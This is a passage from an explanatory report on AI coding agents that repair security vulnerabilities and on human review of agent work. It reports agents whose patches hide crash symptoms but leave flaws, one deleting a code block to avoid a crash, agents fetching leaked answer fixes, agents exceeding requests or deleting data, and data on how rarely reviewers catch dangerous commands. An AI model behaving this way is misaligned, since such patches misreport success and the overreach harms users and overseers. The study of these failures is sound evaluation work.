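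AI can also do better than unaided professionals on some well-defined tasks. The first version of *First, do NOHARM* reported that the best models gave safer recommendations than generalist physicians working without AI. The comparison is fairer than most because both were given the same cases. However, generalists would normally refer these questions to a specialist, and a written case gives no chance to examine the patient or ask another question. The study also compared only advice, so it can't show that an agent would be safe to place orders in a hospital's records.

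In other work, an agent can help without making the final decision. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, told Goldman about a security system in which agents investigate alerts, filter out false alarms and decide which alerts need attention. Without the agents, analysts would be left with thousands of warnings, some of which they might never read. Mistakes can do serious harm, because the system may block real customers or let an attacker in. Vootkuri still thinks most business agents need supervision, and he puts strict limits on the ones in his system.

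The comparison is much less settled for military crises. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios, partly because experts disagree so sharply that a fair baseline would need a large and varied group. They cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China conflict, but those models are now old. Human players also know that a wargame isn't real, which may make them bolder than they would be in office.

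A fair comparison of agents and engineers on live computer systems would count how often each causes data loss per thousand changes of the same kind, with the same permissions and backups. The reports of deleted databases have not included such figures. An engineer with the same key could have deleted PocketOS's data just as quickly, and people had already decided to keep the backups in the same place as the data.

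## Fixing security vulnerabilities

A wrong security patch is a serious mistake that can look like a success. It may stop the crash that exposed the flaw, and the program's owner may not look at the code again until somebody attacks it. Agents can now stop most such crashes, but people who read the patches closely find that many leave the flaw in place or break something else.

### Why a vulnerability belongs to a whole system

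A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner would not allow. Suppose a web shop has a function that opens an invoice by its file name. The download page takes the name from the web address, so a customer who requests `march.pdf` sees March's invoice. An attacker can request `../passwords.txt`, where `..` means "the folder above", and read the shop's passwords.

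An agent could stop this attack on the download page by rejecting any file name that contains two dots, but the attacker could still use the page that emails invoices, which calls the same function. Moving the check into the function would protect both pages, but it would break the nightly backup if the backup uses that function to copy a settings file from the folder above. A stricter check that also rejects slashes would prevent customers from downloading invoices in yearly folders, such as `2025/march.pdf`.

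The line that opens the file is harmless if the shop's own backup program supplies the name, but dangerous if a stranger does. Security engineers call the place where outsiders' data enters a system a "trust boundary". To repair the flaw properly, an agent has to look beyond that line to learn which callers pass on outsiders' data, what other paths lead to the same code, and which behaviour users rely on.

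### From crash report to patch

Fuzzing uncovers many flaws by having one program feed another a huge number of odd inputs until something crashes. The input that causes the crash can serve as the proof-of-concept input. Meta's (2025) announcement of AutoPatchBench, a test of AI-written fixes for such crashes, divides the repair into four steps: analysing the crash report, finding the root cause, patching the code and verifying the fix.

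Finding the cause is hard because a program can crash far from the mistake in its code. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) traces one such flaw through mruby, a version of the programming language Ruby. mruby's compiler translates a script into simple instructions, which its virtual machine runs. Both follow the same rule for arguments, the values a script passes to a function. Up to 14 arguments go into separate slots, while 15 or more go into a single list.

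In one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments in separate slots. The virtual machine counted 15, expected a list, and treated the first argument as the list's address. It then read memory that it should not have touched. A proper repair goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the crash report, which names the functions that were running when the program failed. They point to the virtual machine.
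2. It asks why 15 separate arguments reached the virtual machine at all, and follows them back to the compiler.
3. It corrects the compiler's limit, as mruby's developers did.
4. The harness builds the patched program to check that the code still compiles, then runs the project's existing tests.
5. The harness replays the proof-of-concept input to see whether the program still crashes.

The agent in this case never traced the crash back to the compiler. Instead, it changed the virtual machine to check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar assignment elsewhere in mruby still caused one. And if the first argument happened to be a list, it passed the new check, and the program used that list's contents as the complete set of arguments, producing wrong results without any error message.

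Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. On 300 tasks from SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark, 81% of the patches by GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness changed a function named in the crash report. Even when the developers had fixed the flaw somewhere else, 64% of the patches changed such a function.

#### A wrong patch that passes the tests

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses a crash in PHP, a language that runs many websites, to show why replaying the input and running existing tests isn't enough to check a patch. PHP's `range()` function returns the list of values between a start and an end. The faulty code decided whether to treat both as text by adding the numbers that PHP uses internally to label their types. A decimal number and an array could have the same total as two pieces of text, so `range(9.9, [])` made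 PHP read a non-text value as text and crash.

PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch that adds a check just before the point of the crash and returns an error unless both values are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's existing tests.

But `range(9.9, '0')` is a valid call, and PHP should convert the text `'0'` to a number and return a list of numbers. The defensive patch returns an error instead, so a security update that included it would break websites that rely on such calls. The patches' results differ only on the test that the maintainers added with their own fix, which checks that this call returns exactly the right list.

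### What people found in 630 patches

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, reports how often such mistakes happen, based on a manual check of every patch. The team tested ten combinations of model and harness on 63 crashes from the final of AIxCC. AIxCC was a competition for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities, organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The combinations used five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and four harnesses, all the latest versions as of February 2026.

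Each agent got the code, the crashing input and the crash report, and had up to three attempts. After each attempt, the harness compiled the program, ran the project's tests, replayed the input and returned any error to the agent. The team then reviewed all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them.

The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57%). In an earlier study of the same flaws, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, fixed 33 (52%). Agents clearly improved in a year, but Team Atlanta ran each of the ten configurations only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

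Of the patches that passed every automatic check, about 20% from the best configurations and about 40% from the weakest were wrong, or "semantically incorrect" in Team Atlanta's terms. The rounded figures imply that about 56 patches from the best configuration passed the checks, compared with about 60 from the weakest. Someone relying only on these checks might therefore have preferred the weakest configuration.

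The team found 145 semantically incorrect patches across 34 of the vulnerabilities and sorted them by cause. The counts add up to more than 145 because some patches had several faults.

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check also made the function stop early and skip later work |
| Treated the symptom, not the cause | 38 | A bigger memory buffer hid a miscalculated size |
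| Added too weak a check | 28 | A size limit still allowed huge memory requests |
| Used the wrong function or type | 15 | The patch trusted a length that an attacker can choose |
| Chose the wrong security strategy | 15 | The patch allowed some risky lookups instead of disabling them all |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch was reasonable but imperfect |

The attacker-chosen length comes from a flaw based on Wireshark, a program that displays network traffic. The function `tvb_reported_length` returns the length stated in a packet of data. The sender can state any length, so a program must not use that number to decide how much memory to read or write. Many agents kept using it in their patches. The function works correctly, so an agent can see the danger only if it knows where the number comes from.

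### Checking patches against a known fix

Reading patches by hand is slow, so other researchers have built stricter automatic checks. Le and colleagues, at Northwestern University, collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, they took the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed it. These tests catch the defensive PHP patch.

Three Claude models ran in the same harness. The agents got a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the program, but not the proof-of-concept input.

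| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the maintainers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 (2025) | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The projects' existing tests barely helped tell these patches apart, since at least 94.6% of each model's patches passed. Le and colleagues call a patch that suppresses the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance.

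Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 17 percentage points, while the rate of stopping the crash rose by 12.5. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that newer models improve only marginally on the maintainers' tests. The gap between the two rates is still large, but it is narrowing.

A maintainers' test is also imperfect. It may require one particular behaviour when another would be just as safe, or fail to check a part of the flaw that the maintainers overlooked. Le and colleagues therefore treat a pass as evidence that a patch fits the maintainers' intentions, not as proof that it is correct.

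#### Harder flaws and unfamiliar code

Shen and colleagues designed PatchBench to make the cause of each flaw difficult to find. They chose 213 flaws in C and C++ programs that the developers had fixed outside the functions named in the crash report. They then moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code so that a model could not simply repeat a published fix from memory.

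A task counted as solved only if the patch passed three kinds of check. The patch had to withstand other inputs, often dozens, that triggered the same flaw. On harmless inputs, the patched program had to produce the same results as a correctly repaired one and cause no new memory errors. It also had to pass the project's unit tests, which check small parts of a program.

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the best of 11 agents, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and withstood the related inputs in 81.7%, but solved only 59.2%. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the share solved to only 61.5%. Of its 81 patches that stopped the crash but failed another check, 41 blocked the symptom with a local condition that other inputs could bypass. Another agent avoided a crash in nDPI, a network traffic analysis tool, by deleting the entire block of code that extracted certain information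 about encrypted connections.

Judging patches only by whether they stopped the crash would also have ranked the agents wrongly. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of crashes and Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped 77.9%, but Gemini solved more tasks (44.1% versus 42.3%).

Memorisation may also inflate scores on well-known bugs. On SEC-bench, about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the code around the flaw. Shen and colleagues consider patches this similar memorised, but resemblance alone doesn't prove it. Some flaws have one natural repair, and an agent that can explore and test the whole program is more likely to find it.

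### Leaked answers and wrongly failed fixes

Even with good tests, a benchmark can give the wrong score if its harness exposes the answer. Le and colleagues found several such cases in separate runs with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- With web search turned on, an agent fetched the developers' fix within its first four tool calls after reading the bug description. It later cited the web page in its report.
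- With the project's full history available, an agent looked up an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line for line. A human developer might well have done the same.
- In an early version of the harness, an agent could read the folder that held the developers' patch, and its own changes came out identical.

The researchers removed the projects' histories and turned off web search for their main experiments, so these leaks don't explain the 61%. Several of the 13 other benchmarks and datasets they surveyed left the full history in place.

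The harness can also mark a correct fix as a failure. In Fiber, a set of tools for building web services, an agent repaired the flaw properly and improved an existing test, which the maintainers had also changed in their own fix. When the harness tried to add the maintainers' version of the test, the edits conflicted, and it recorded a failure without running the test. Le and colleagues report that such conflicts can affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Their harness now restores the original test files before adding the maintainers' versions.

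In another case, every command seemed to take two minutes. Claude Code was sending each one to a second model for a safety check, and the researchers' network had no connection to that model. Big projects were delayed most because they need more commands, so on a benchmark with a time limit, the delay could have looked like a lack of skill.

If developers use such results as rewards in training, a leaked answer reinforces copying and a wrongly failed fix discourages good work.

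### Six complex vulnerabilities

The lowest success rate comes from the new research lab of 1Password, a password-manager company. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested agents on six serious vulnerabilities whose proper fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code. One of them, known as Copy Fail, lets an ordinary user take control of a Linux computer. The vulnerabilities were disclosed so recently that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

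Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 generated 6,480 patches under three conditions, ranging from a single attempt to free exploration, with nine prompts for each flaw. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the right fix. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the published fix.

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the remaining 6,080 patches had these results:

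| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could get the program to run commands hidden in ordinary text. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the text before it reached the component that ran it. A sound fix would replace that component with a restricted one that can't run dangerous commands, whatever characters the text contains.

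Both published sets of figures show that incorrect guidance cut the clean-fix rate by more than half compared with carefully checked guidance, but they differ on the size of the drop. 1Password's revised summary gives rates of 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. The original paper from August gave 65.0% and 15.2%, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique on a security blog. 1Password updated the paper in October, but its summary doesn't explain the difference.

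#### How far to trust the result

Thousands of patches provide plenty of evidence about the six vulnerabilities tested, but it is hard to generalize from so few, especially since the researchers chose difficult ones. 1Password acknowledges that success varied considerably among the six. After publication, it received feedback that the agents' working conditions might have limited what they could do.

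Another weakness is that the two models under test graded the patches. Mierczuk and colleagues explain that the study averaged two grades for each patch, one from the model that wrote it, starting with a fresh context, and one from the other model. flyingpenguin cites the paper's finding that the automatic grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time.

Of the 783 patches that agents wrote for Copy Fail, 248 repeated a known counting error, and the graders caught only 24 of those. The graders' model answer was the Linux maintainers' first fix, which contained the same error. The study did not measure how often human engineers produce a clean fix under the same conditions, so it can't show that agents do worse than people.

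Graders that miss errors make agents look better than they are, while wrong guidance and restrictive conditions make them look worse than they would in a well-run project. The 26.0% is better read as evidence that agents can struggle with complex repairs when given unreliable information than as an estimate of how often they fix ordinary flaws.

1Password also had a commercial interest in a striking result, since it sells security products and used the study to launch its lab. Some of the study's critics have interests too. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, faults the paper for arithmetic errors and for ignoring earlier research such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. She links to a post that calls the benchmark misleading. The post is by Trail of Bits, a security company that used to employ her and that works with OpenAI on a patching project the paper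 criticises. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches, so other researchers can regrade them.

### Choosing among several patches

Since different agents make different mistakes, a team can collect patches from several and choose the best. Team Atlanta tested this by giving GPT-5.3 Codex a set of patches for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks. They told the model that some might still be wrong and asked it to pick the one most likely to be correct.

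On flaws for which at least one agent had produced a semantically incorrect patch, selected patches were correct more often than any single agent's with three to ten candidates, except with seven or eight, when selection only matched the best agent. Three candidates gave the best average result, and adding more raised the cost but did not reliably improve the results.

Team Atlanta suggests that comparison makes faults easier to see. A patch that corrects a miscalculated size looks better next to one that only enlarges the buffer. The selector may also have chosen well because most of the candidates were good.

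Two benchmarks show how many more tasks could be solved by a selector that always picked a correct fix when any agent produced one. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and repair flaws without being told their type or location. Its best agent solved 198 of 250 tasks, while 226 were solved by at least one of the three leading agents. On PatchBench, 146 of 213 tasks were solved by at least one of the 11 agents, only 20 more than the best agent solved alone. Selection could not help with the other 67, because no agent solved them.

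### AIxCC, CodeMender and the people involved

AIxCC shows that automated repair can deal with a wide range of flaws. The final covered 24 open-source projects in C and Java, and by 2026 ordinary coding agents could correctly repair most of its 63 test flaws. But the evaluation relied on people. Security experts wrote the flaws by hand so that models could not already know the fixes, and researchers read the patches afterwards to find out which were correct. Shen and colleagues cite a review of the competition in which 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code were wrong despite passing all the automatic checks.

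The specialised systems from the competition have lost their lead. On PatchBench, Team Atlanta's Atlantis solved 48.4% of tasks, Trail of Bits' Buttercup 42.7% and Theori's RoboDuck 29.6%. Buttercup and RoboDuck used GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 59.2% in Codex. Some of Atlantis's components follow fixed procedures designed for weaker models. One can change only a single function in each patch, so it cannot make a fix that requires changing two.

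Google DeepMind's CodeMender has worked on software that people use. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, including some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. In one case, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but CodeMender traced the cause to how the program tracked nested elements in a document.

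The agent uses a debugger and a code browser to look for the cause of a vulnerability, and tests its changes with fuzzing and other program-analysis tools. A separate model compares the old and new code for unintended changes. At the time of the announcement, human researchers also reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, whose maintainers then decided whether to accept it. The 72 fixes are good evidence that this combination works, but we can't tell from them how reliable the agent is on its own, because Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the reviewers rejected.

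CodeMender can also prevent whole classes of flaws. Its developers used it to annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler checks the limits of each memory buffer. An attacker had earlier used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without any action by their owners. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw impossible to exploit. An agent adding annotations doesn't have to find the cause of each flaw, but it must still avoid breaking the program.

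A newer project involves even more people. Dozens of Trail of Bits engineers worked with maintainers and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in the first week they produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports across 19 software projects, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026).

### Why the success rates differ

The studies give very different answers to the question of how often agents fix vulnerabilities:

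| Study | Flaws | Main standard of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench | 250 tasks, with no hint about the flaw | Automatic checks | 79% for the best agent, with up to four attempts |
| Team Atlanta | 63, written for AIxCC | People read every patch | 71% for the best configurations |
| Le and colleagues | 112 past bugs | Maintainers' tests | 61% for Opus 4.7 |
| Shen and colleagues | 213, with causes far from the crash | Related inputs, program results and unit tests | 59% for the best agent |
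| 1Password | 6 recent and complex | Grades from two models | 26% on average |

Newer models don't explain the differences in success rates. The agents in Team Atlanta's test were older than the best ones on PatchBench, yet they succeeded more often. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, solved 56.8% of PatchBench's tasks, and it was also one of the two models that averaged 26% in 1Password's study.

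The difficulty of the flaws probably matters more. Team Atlanta's set covers a broad range without focusing on hard ones, whereas PatchBench includes only flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes, and 1Password chose flaws that needed changes in several places. The 1Password figure is also an average that includes poor prompts, while the other rates in the table come from the strongest agents tested.

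The information an agent is given at the start also has a large effect, though it helps much more with stopping the crash than with producing the fix the maintainers wanted. When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each program, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but its pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. For Go programs, showing the model a readable proof of concept raised the share of crashes it stopped from 69% to 95%, but its pass rate on the maintainers' tests only from 42% to 48%.

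Missing context can even keep a patch from compiling. In the AIxCC semifinal, Team Atlanta ran an agent 20 times on a flaw in the web server nginx, and only 5 of its patches compiled. When the team added two definitions from another part of the code to the agent's context, 18 of 20 compiled.

Finally, the studies define a correct patch differently. A check that only replays the original input accepts the mruby patch, while an overly strict check rejects good patches that differ from the expected one. *CWE-bench* warns that teams face the same two risks when they use automatic checks to accept or reject patches. Even PatchBench's demanding checks miss some errors. When Shen and colleagues read patches that had passed, they found 7.1% of those from Codex still left part of the cause in place.

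### What a reviewer knows that the tests don't

The strictest checks in these studies depend on an existing correct fix. The maintainers' test for `range()` came with their patch, and PatchBench compares each program with a correctly repaired copy. An agent that repairs a newly discovered flaw has neither such a test nor a repaired copy. Its harness can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but that comparison can't distinguish necessary changes in behaviour from harmful ones.

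A reviewer who knows the system can fill some of this gap. A PHP developer knows that websites mix numbers and text in calls to `range()`, even if no existing test covers that case. A Wireshark developer knows that whoever sends a packet controls its reported length. An mruby developer would ask why the compiler passed along loose arguments, and which other functions expect a list. Once reviewers explain such things, a team can turn many of them into tests for the next patch.

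Other questions depend on what the owner is willing to give up. One of Team Atlanta's cases involved a variant of a well-known flaw in Log4j, a program that keeps records of what other software does. Log4j could look up information from other computers while it wrote a record, which attackers could abuse. Many agents restricted the lookups to certain protocols, but the correct fix was to disable them. That fix might well fail a project's existing tests, which would still check that the lookups work.

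## What human review catches, misses and costs

In the Log4j case, somebody had to decide whether the lookups were worth the risk. An agent can set out the options, but the decision belongs to whoever owns the program. Such decisions usually return to people through human review, in which a person examines an agent's output or proposed action before it takes effect. This works only if the reviewer notices that a decision is needed.

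### What a reviewer can add

A human reviewer can supply requirements that nobody wrote down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions with planted bugs. Some functions were wrong only because they broke an industry convention. For example, one calculated insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. Depending on the convention and the model, the AI reviewers found from none to all of the bugs. These rates mean little because each experiment used only five functions, but a person who works with premiums already knows to use the actual number of days.

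The person who made a request also knows what it was meant to cover, so they can see at once when an agent has done unwanted extra work, even if that work passes every test. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. In about a tenth of the problems it identified, the agent had done more than the developer asked. Some agents treated a question as permission to change the code.

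Some reviewers also have the authority to accept a risk and can answer for the result. For example, they may leave a hospital system unpatched until the weekend because a restart would interrupt care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading doesn't meet that condition.

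### How often reviewers notice mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by approving a dangerous command and the second by missing a flaw because the tests passed.

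Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test of human review with agents. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

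Anthropic's automatic check, a separate model that examines each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic was comparing its own product with the practice it wanted to replace. The testers also had no data of their own at risk, so an engineer with access to a live system might be more careful. But even an engineer who caught three times as many of the commands would miss 59% of them. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 99% of the time and loses 10,000 with each mistake, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves an average of 13.60 per action, less than the 20 each review costs.

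A flaw in finished code can be harder to spot than a dangerous command in a request, because it may not show at all. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence of a defect. A security patch that stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place has a silent defect.

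Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not make them review it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, the study's measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. The study did not measure how many faults they found.

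#### Effort and expertise

Outside programming, the size of automation bias depends on the task and the people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who could correct an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and measured a rate of automation bias below 10% in both groups.

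Experts may also do better at their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. A maintainer is better placed than a paid tester to review a patch to a familiar program, if they have time to read it.

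### When agents produce more than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main program. By April 2026, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

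The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
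| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many others without commenting.

Yet the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the lost review had caught few defects, or the automated reviewers made up for it. But He and colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that reversals don't measure how easy the code is to maintain. A security flaw, for example, could stay in the program for years without causing a reversal. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so its experience may not be typical.

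AI-written changes may also take more of a reviewer's time. At this company, they took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance, even after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Human review also seems to be getting less thorough in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines declined for all kinds of pull request. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

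#### The backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities

Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* relays an analysis by the security company Tuskira, which found that only about 6% of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities had a visible patch. The figure comes from Anthropic's own public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes it as listing 97 patches by 22 May. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the numbers:

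| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share doubled, but the backlog nearly tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers patched about three.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and have had little time to patch those in the latest reports. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. VulnCheck, a security company, put the share much lower, at 0.8% about five months into the project, but it divided the fixes by all 26,153 findings, most of which no maintainer had received. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote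 in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data seemed fishy, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

At several stages, human work limits how quickly vulnerabilities found by AI get fixed. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94.2%, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Anthropic describes the bottleneck as the human capacity to sort, report and fix the flaws. Companies that use the software then have to test each patch before installing it, which Tuskira estimates takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages.

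Maintainers also receive reports from other people using AI tools. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Linux creator Linus Torvalds calls the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people report the same bugs. The file-transfer project cURL stopped paying for reports, and most of the junk reports ended. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, now expects the growing number of good reports to overload maintainers. Agents could draft the missing patches, but someone would still have to read them, because many agent patches that pass every check are wrong.

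### Where to put the review

An organisation can ask people to approve each action an agent takes, or only fewer, larger decisions. The two arrangements catch different mistakes, and each can become routine approval in a different way.

| Design | What it catches | What it costs | How it becomes routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Any dangerous step, before it happens | Constant interruption | Nearly all requests are harmless, so people click without reading |
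| Approve only irreversible actions | Deletions, payments, messages and leaks | Few interruptions, but something must sort the actions correctly | The list grows until requests are frequent again, or people add exceptions |
| Review the plan | Misunderstood goals and poor methods | Some minutes at the start, when changes are cheap | Plans look alike and people skim them |
| Review the finished work | Errors in the result, including unwanted extras | The most reading, and too late to stop harmful actions | The tests pass, so people approve without comment |
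| Review a random sample | Frequent errors and changes over time | The least reading, but most mistakes take effect | Months without a finding make people stop looking hard |

The first design, in which the agent asks permission before acting, has weakened the most visibly. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but many users skip approval altogether. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, this rises to over 40% by about the 750th session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks turned off.

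In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check, which replaces most approval requests, the default for new sessions on several plans. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users may have chosen the two modes for different kinds of work, and another model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

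Limiting approval to irreversible actions requires knowing which actions are irreversible. The PocketOS agent misjudged its own deletion, so an agent shouldn't make that decision alone. An early version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history. When consent is unclear, it makes sense to ask the user, who knows what they meant.

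People engage more with plans than with individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely express a preference rather than correct a mistake, but they show that people are reading the plans. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed preferred to check in at milestones. But reviewers can't tell from a plan what will go wrong later, and the agent may depart from it.

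Most of what reviewers read is the finished work. In the same survey, 13 of the 21 respondents worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but they still described supervision as demanding, and 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex or harder to maintain.

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's work takes less time than reviewing all of it, but it only estimates the error rate and leaves most errors uncorrected. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A person who carefully checks 300 at random will find about three errors and miss about 97. There is about a 5% chance that the sample contains no errors. Sampling is acceptable for small refunds that the company can correct later, but not for large payments that it can't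 recover.

### What can take some of the load

Tests can replace part of human review if their author hasn't seen the agent's solution and so doesn't share its assumptions. But they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a newly discovered vulnerability may not have a good test yet.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. But the specification can be wrong or incomplete. For example, a proof that a web shop's invoice function never opens a file outside the invoice folder doesn't show that it keeps one customer from reading another's invoices. People also have to write and check the specification, which is hard when the goal is open-ended.

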